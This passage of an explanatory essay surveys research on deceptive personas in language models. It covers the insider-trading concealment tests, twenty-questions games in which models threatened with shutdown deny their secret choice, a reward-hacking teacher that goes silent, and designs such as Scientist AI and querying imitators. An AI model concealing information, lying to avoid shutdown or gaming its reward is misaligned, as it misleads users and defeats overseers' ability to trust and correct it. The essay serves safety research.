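Examining the network before the occasion to lie wouldn't identify the 1 percent of conversations that will contain lies either, because conversations with the same text have the same internal activity. At best, researchers would find a faint trace of the deceptive persona in all of them.

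In theory, more training data might not remove a persona like this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an ideal predictor whose hypotheses are computer programs, with each extra bit of length halving a program's prior weight. For every program that imitates a trusted person, another imitates that person until some unprecedented event and then does something else. If the extra code takes ten bits, the second program starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight. That ratio stays the same until the event happens, because the two programs make identical predictions until then. More data from the trusted person only rules out programs that would have switched at an event that has already occurred. The argument explains how a waiting persona could survive training, but a real network is not an ideal predictor, and nobody knows how much weight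 a real chatbot gives to such a persona.

### When a false answer is a lie

The calculation assumed that testers can recognise a lie. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. The output alone can't establish deceit. For example, one coin flip could decide whether a statement includes "I will trade on insider information", and another whether it includes "I will admit this to the user". A system that acts on the statement would trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, even though nothing in the system chose concealment for its effect on anyone.

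Shkolnikov describes four mistaken inferences that researchers make about deception. Each has a corresponding check.

| Error | Mistaken inference | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice or reason, so it had one at the time | Compare with a case where the transcript contains the choice |
| Selection misattribution | The program drew a false answer, so the model favoured it | Read the probabilities before the draw |
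| Utility misattribution | The model favoured a false answer, so it did so because misleading someone would help | Change what the falsehood gains or what the recipient knows |
| Emergence misattribution | The model misled someone to gain an advantage, so it came up with the strategy itself | Compare supplying a goal with supplying the strategy |

The guessing games described earlier illustrate deferred commitment. Shkolnikov's test of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B illustrates the second error. Each model was given a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how often something happened. Under the usual sampling settings, a false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

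Checking the network's probabilities is sensible, but it can miss a rare deceptive persona. If that persona has a weight of 1 percent, the network makes the true answer 99 times as likely as the lie, so a researcher who looked only at which answer ranked higher would attribute all of the persona's lies to random sampling. Sampling did select the lie, but it may also have selected a persona that will keep lying.

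A model's next statements can help show whether a false statement was deception or a mistake. Suppose a deceptive persona that always makes false statements starts with a weight of 0.01, and the honest persona makes them by mistake 1 percent of the time. The deceptive persona's weight rises to about 0.50 after one false statement and 0.99 after two. A model with no such persona would go back to favouring the truth. Researchers don't have to wait for the model to make a false statement, because they can write one into the transcript and measure the probabilities of what comes next. A deceptive persona with a starting weight of one in a million would reach even odds after three inserted false statements. Researchers would have to estimate how often honest speakers make mistakes, and a model might treat text it didn't write differently from its own.

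### Does it matter what the recipient knows?

To test for the third error, Shkolnikov rebuilt a stock-trading scenario that Scheurer and colleagues had used with GPT-4 in 2023. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Amy, a manager, then asks whether Alpha received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured the model's concealment preference, which is the probability of the concealing answer divided by the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers.

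In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha's report tells her, and in the other she has already seen the tip. The answer didn't affect the trade's profits in either version. Both models leaned further towards concealment when Amy hadn't seen the tip, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13.

This is evidence that the chance to mislead someone affects what these models tend to say, since a general bias towards false answers wouldn't depend on what Amy knew. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "No" was the concealing answer, but only 8 and 1 when the question was reversed. A follow-up experiment was meant to test whether the effect came from the report's power to change Amy's beliefs. The first run failed its checks, and the second was inconclusive.

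The motive was harder to identify. Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns raised concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment protected the profits. The instruction still raised concealment, by 3 and 4 points, when concealment forfeited the profits, whereas a model pursuing profit should have concealed less. Perhaps the words "maximise quarterly returns" call up a shady trader whatever the incentives. However, the models were often wrong when asked which answer would cost money, so Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

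For the fourth error, Shkolnikov compared two prompts. Both gave Alpha a goal and described circumstances in which concealment would serve it, but the second added a sentence stating the tactic, which was to present the trade as the result of public analysis. That sentence raised concealment preference by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When Shkolnikov let the models reason first and cut off the reasoning before it stated an answer, the gaps were still 36 and 29 points. The models therefore didn't reliably work out the tactic from the goal. Where they did conceal without instructions, they may have learned to do so from stories about insider trading.

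None of these measurements shows how many personas are involved. Suppose the preference for concealment rises from 20 to 50 percent when Amy doesn't know. The prompt might have shifted weight towards characters who always conceal, or a single character might have become more willing to conceal. To tell these apart, as with the misaligned answers after fine-tuning, researchers would have to ask several such questions in each conversation and see whether the concealing answers cluster in particular conversations.

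### Lying in Twenty Questions

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used a fork test to look for lies under threat. The researchers told three models from 2024 and 2025 to secretly choose an object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. After a few questions that left several objects possible, they copied the conversation into "parallel worlds", one for each remaining object, and asked in each world whether the model had chosen that object. They counted a game as deceptive if the model said "no" in every world. The table shows the percentage of deceptive games.

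| Model | No stakes | Told what counts as losing | Threatened with shutdown for losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1.28 | 26.72 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0 | 0.32 | 42.00 |

The models that Marioriyad and colleagues tested had a choice to lie about. They had to fill in a field called "selected object" on every turn, and each parallel world inherited the conversation so far, so the choice was in the text, where models can keep it reliably. The zero rates without a threat also show that these models didn't deny everything by default. In contrast, when Huang and colleagues asked models about secret numbers, eleven of the 17 denied nearly every number without any threat.

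The objection still partly holds, because the measure uses only the "yes" or "no" answers. A model that had written "apple" could write "pear" in the new field when asked about the apple, and then truthfully answer "no". That would break the rule against changing objects, but the model wouldn't be denying a choice it still held. Comparing the field before and after the fork would show which had happened. The measure is also lenient, because it would count a model that confirmed two different objects as honest.

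Marioriyad and colleagues set the temperature to zero and repeated each game with the list in every possible order. The 42 percent is therefore the share of set-ups in which "no" was the most likely answer in every world, not the weight of a dishonest persona. A dishonest persona with a weight of 1 percent, or even 30 percent, would normally score zero on this test, so testing at temperature zero is a poor way to look for rare personas.

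The threat changed the models' behaviour, since the games were otherwise the same. It may have done so by changing which character the models played. AIs that lie to avoid being shut down are common in fiction, and a prompt that mentions termination makes such a character more likely. A user would be misled either way, but the result doesn't show that the network has a goal of avoiding shutdown that persists when it plays a different character.

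### Misleading answers without a liar

A chatbot could also mislead people systematically without voicing a dishonest persona. *The persona selection model* gives an example with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer knowledgeably in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to voice an Alice who pretends not to know, or it could voice Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case neither persona lies, because Bob really doesn't know about those Olympics and Alice never answers questions about them.

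The user gets the same misleading reply in both cases, but an investigator would find different things inside the network. Marks and colleagues expect a deceptive persona to be fairly easy to detect, because the network would represent its deception much as it represents deceptive people in the pre-training text. Researchers could train a detector on those examples, and it should respond to the lying Alice. There is no reason to expect it to respond to Bob, so researchers should look for the switch in his case.

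Follow-up questions would help. After the denial, an investigator could ask who won the 2022 World Cup. If the model treats the denial as evidence that Bob is speaking, it should also claim not to know this or anything else that happened after 2020. Alice would be able to answer, but so would a model that switches to Bob only for questions about the Olympics. Telling that model from the lying Alice would still require looking inside the network.

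Neither averaging nor sampling by posterior weight would produce a switch that depends on the topic in this way, because a mention of the 2024 Olympics is, if anything, evidence that the speaker has heard of them. It would take something like the router described earlier, which picks whichever persona training rewarded. It isn't clear that the system is deceitful by Shkolnikov's definition, because the intent to mislead would have to lie in the router or in the developers' choice of training data.

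### Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour

Investigators usually push a model towards the behaviour they want to study so that they don't have to collect hundreds of thousands of conversations. They might tell it to be deceptive, or alter its internal activity by adding a pattern linked with deception. But this may produce a different kind of deception from the kind that would appear unprompted.

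Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, measured how serious the problem is. If S is the set of responses that show a behaviour, the aim is to draw a response y from

P(y | S) = P(y) / P(S) for y in S

This is the model's own distribution, restricted to the responses that show the behaviour. The researchers used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts. They labelled every response for seven behaviours that a simple text search can find, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. From these they built 21 tasks in which the behaviour's rate ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in ten.

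They then compared methods of producing the behaviour in at least 10 percent of responses. They mainly measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same text. It is zero if the distributions match.

No method was both faithful and light on compute. Writing a good system prompt or adjusting the model's activity took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model. Fine-tuning on genuine examples kept improving and overtook those methods after about a million uses, though most of that compute went into finding the examples. None of the more sophisticated training methods that Xun and colleagues tested clearly outperformed this fine-tuning.

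In one task, the model was asked "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?", a question it answers with swearing about once in 18,000 responses. A genuine example was a muddled definition with a swear word in the middle. Fine-tuning produced similar text, with a divergence of about 4 from the true distribution, but required 3.7 million uses of the model. The best prompt required 19,000 uses, but it made the model swear at the user, and the divergence was about 25. This means that a typical response was tens of billions of times more probable under the prompt than in the true distribution. Steering the model's activity mostly produced gibberish.

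Prompting and steering did no better on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two behaviours that needed a language model as judge, including falsely claiming to have a body. Deception should be harder still, because spotting a lie requires knowing the truth. The benchmark also fixes the prompt in advance, but an investigator looking for a waiting persona doesn't know which occasion would bring it out. Xun and colleagues point out that the same approach could also cover prompts if another model played the user.

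An instruction such as "behave like a deceptive AI" may reveal little about how a chatbot would deceive someone in ordinary use. It probably raises the weight of a stock villain persona, which may be much easier to detect than one that lies rarely and plausibly.

### Designs that average on purpose

Some researchers want to choose the rule for combining hypotheses instead of leaving it to training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out a research plan for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the fullest argument for its central part, a predictor that estimates Bayesian posterior probabilities. The design works in three stages:

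1. Software rewrites the training text so that it separates facts from claims. "The drug is safe" becomes "The company said that the drug is safe", and whether the drug is safe becomes a separate, unobserved variable.
2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability of any such statement. It can answer directly, or average over explanations that a second component proposes.
3. Before the system releases an answer or takes an action, the predictor estimates how much harm that could cause. If the risk is too high, the system withholds it.

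A small example shows the advantage of averaging. Suppose a company claims its drug is safe, and there are two possible explanations. With probability 0.8, the drug is safe and harms 1 percent of patients. With probability 0.2, the company is hiding a defect and the drug harms half of them. A model that imitated the company would say the drug is safe. Averaging over the explanations gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108, or 10.8 percent. If the system blocks anything with a risk above 5 percent, it will always block the drug when it averages, but only one time in five when it samples one explanation and relies on it.

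Averaging over hypotheses can make a chatbot lie in 1 percent of its conversations, because the chatbot samples from its probabilities and so sometimes acts on an unlikely hypothesis. The same averaging is useful in a safety check, which uses the probability as a number and can count the unlikely hypothesis as a risk every time. But an average over a few sampled explanations will often leave out the rare ones. Ten independent samples miss an explanation with a weight of 1 percent about nine times in ten, so the component that proposes explanations would have to search deliberately for unlikely dangers.

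Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is itself deceptive. They prove the bound

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Among predictors with similar training loss, at most a share R would be dangerous, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. The paper argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that C should be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. It supports these expectations with arguments rather than measurements, and nobody has yet built a system that meets all its requirements. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes or from data that fail to reveal a danger.

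The main objection is that a predictor's answers might not reflect what it has learned, which researchers call the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explains that a model normally needs examples of a variable before one can reliably query it about that variable, and nobody has examples of unobserved causes. Bengio and colleagues reply that their predictor expresses unobserved causes in the same natural language as observed facts, so it can generalise from one to the other. Its explanations also have to improve its predictions, which penalises plausible explanations that don't. They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, since a network could have beliefs that it never expresses in words.

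*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) takes a more cautious approach and looks for a bound on harm that holds under the true theory, whichever that is. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of an action never exceeds

max over theories i of P(i | data) × P(harm | i) / (δ × P(true theory))

where the last term is the prior weight of the true theory. The bound can be very loose. In the drug example, the largest product is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.5 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 4, which is no help because a probability can't exceed 1. It becomes useful only when every theory that predicts harm has lost nearly all its weight. Someone also has to estimate the prior weight of a theory they can't identify.

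### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that acts on its own only as far as its leading hypotheses agree. It learns from a human demonstrator, and its hypotheses are about what the demonstrator would do. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those above it.
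2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
3. It draws an action from these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

With personas A and B as the hypotheses, "yes" and "no" each get a probability of 0.1, so the imitator queries the demonstrator 80 percent of the time. With the honest and deceptive personas, it never needs to query in ordinary conversation, because the two personas agree there. When there is an occasion to deceive, the deceptive persona gives the truth a probability of zero and the honest persona gives a lie a probability of zero, so the imitator always queries. An honest answer from the demonstrator then rules out the deceptive hypothesis. The imitator also avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, because it updates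 only on the demonstrator's actions and not on its own.

This works only if α is low enough. An α of 0.001 keeps a deceptive hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, but an α of 0.05 drops it. Dropping it does no harm if the demonstrator is honest. But if the weights were reversed, an α of 0.05 would drop the honest hypothesis, and the imitator would lie without asking.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − α/w of always staying among the leading ones, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often, but the guarantee is weak. With two possible actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 5 × 10¹⁵. The imitator did much better in their toy example, where it had about half a million hypotheses and learned to choose restaurants for a travel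 agent's three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left.

The proofs assume that one of the hypotheses describes the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say is often unrealistic. Choosing α well also requires estimating w, and they have no general method for doing so. The imitator copies whatever the demonstrator does, so a demonstrator who lies in a given situation would teach it to lie in that situation.

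Developers often limit post-training by penalising or capping a model's KL divergence from a reference model that predicts human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor that requires its leading hypotheses to agree would be a safer reference than one that averages over them. If the averaging predictor gives a deceptive persona a weight of 1 percent, a model that adopts that persona permanently has a divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6, over the entire conversation. A reward for deception could easily outweigh this. Under the agreement rule, a lie that any leading hypothesis excludes has a probability of zero, so a model that could tell that lie would have infinite divergence from the reference.

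They tested part of this argument by training the base model Mixtral 8x7B to act as a teacher. The agent earned more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive, and its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation was limited to either 10 or 20. It learned to say nothing, after which the student tended to say nothing too, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came early in the conversation, when the agent first went silent, and staying silent added little more. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's transcripts over those of the agent with the limit of 20 in 89 percent of comparisons.

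Silence is harmless, but the experiment shows how a reward can draw out simple behaviour that an averaging model rarely produces on its own. The researchers couldn't test their proposed alternative, an agreement rule, because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for a large language model. Training several models and checking whether they agree might approximate the rule, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might leave out the same hypothesis.
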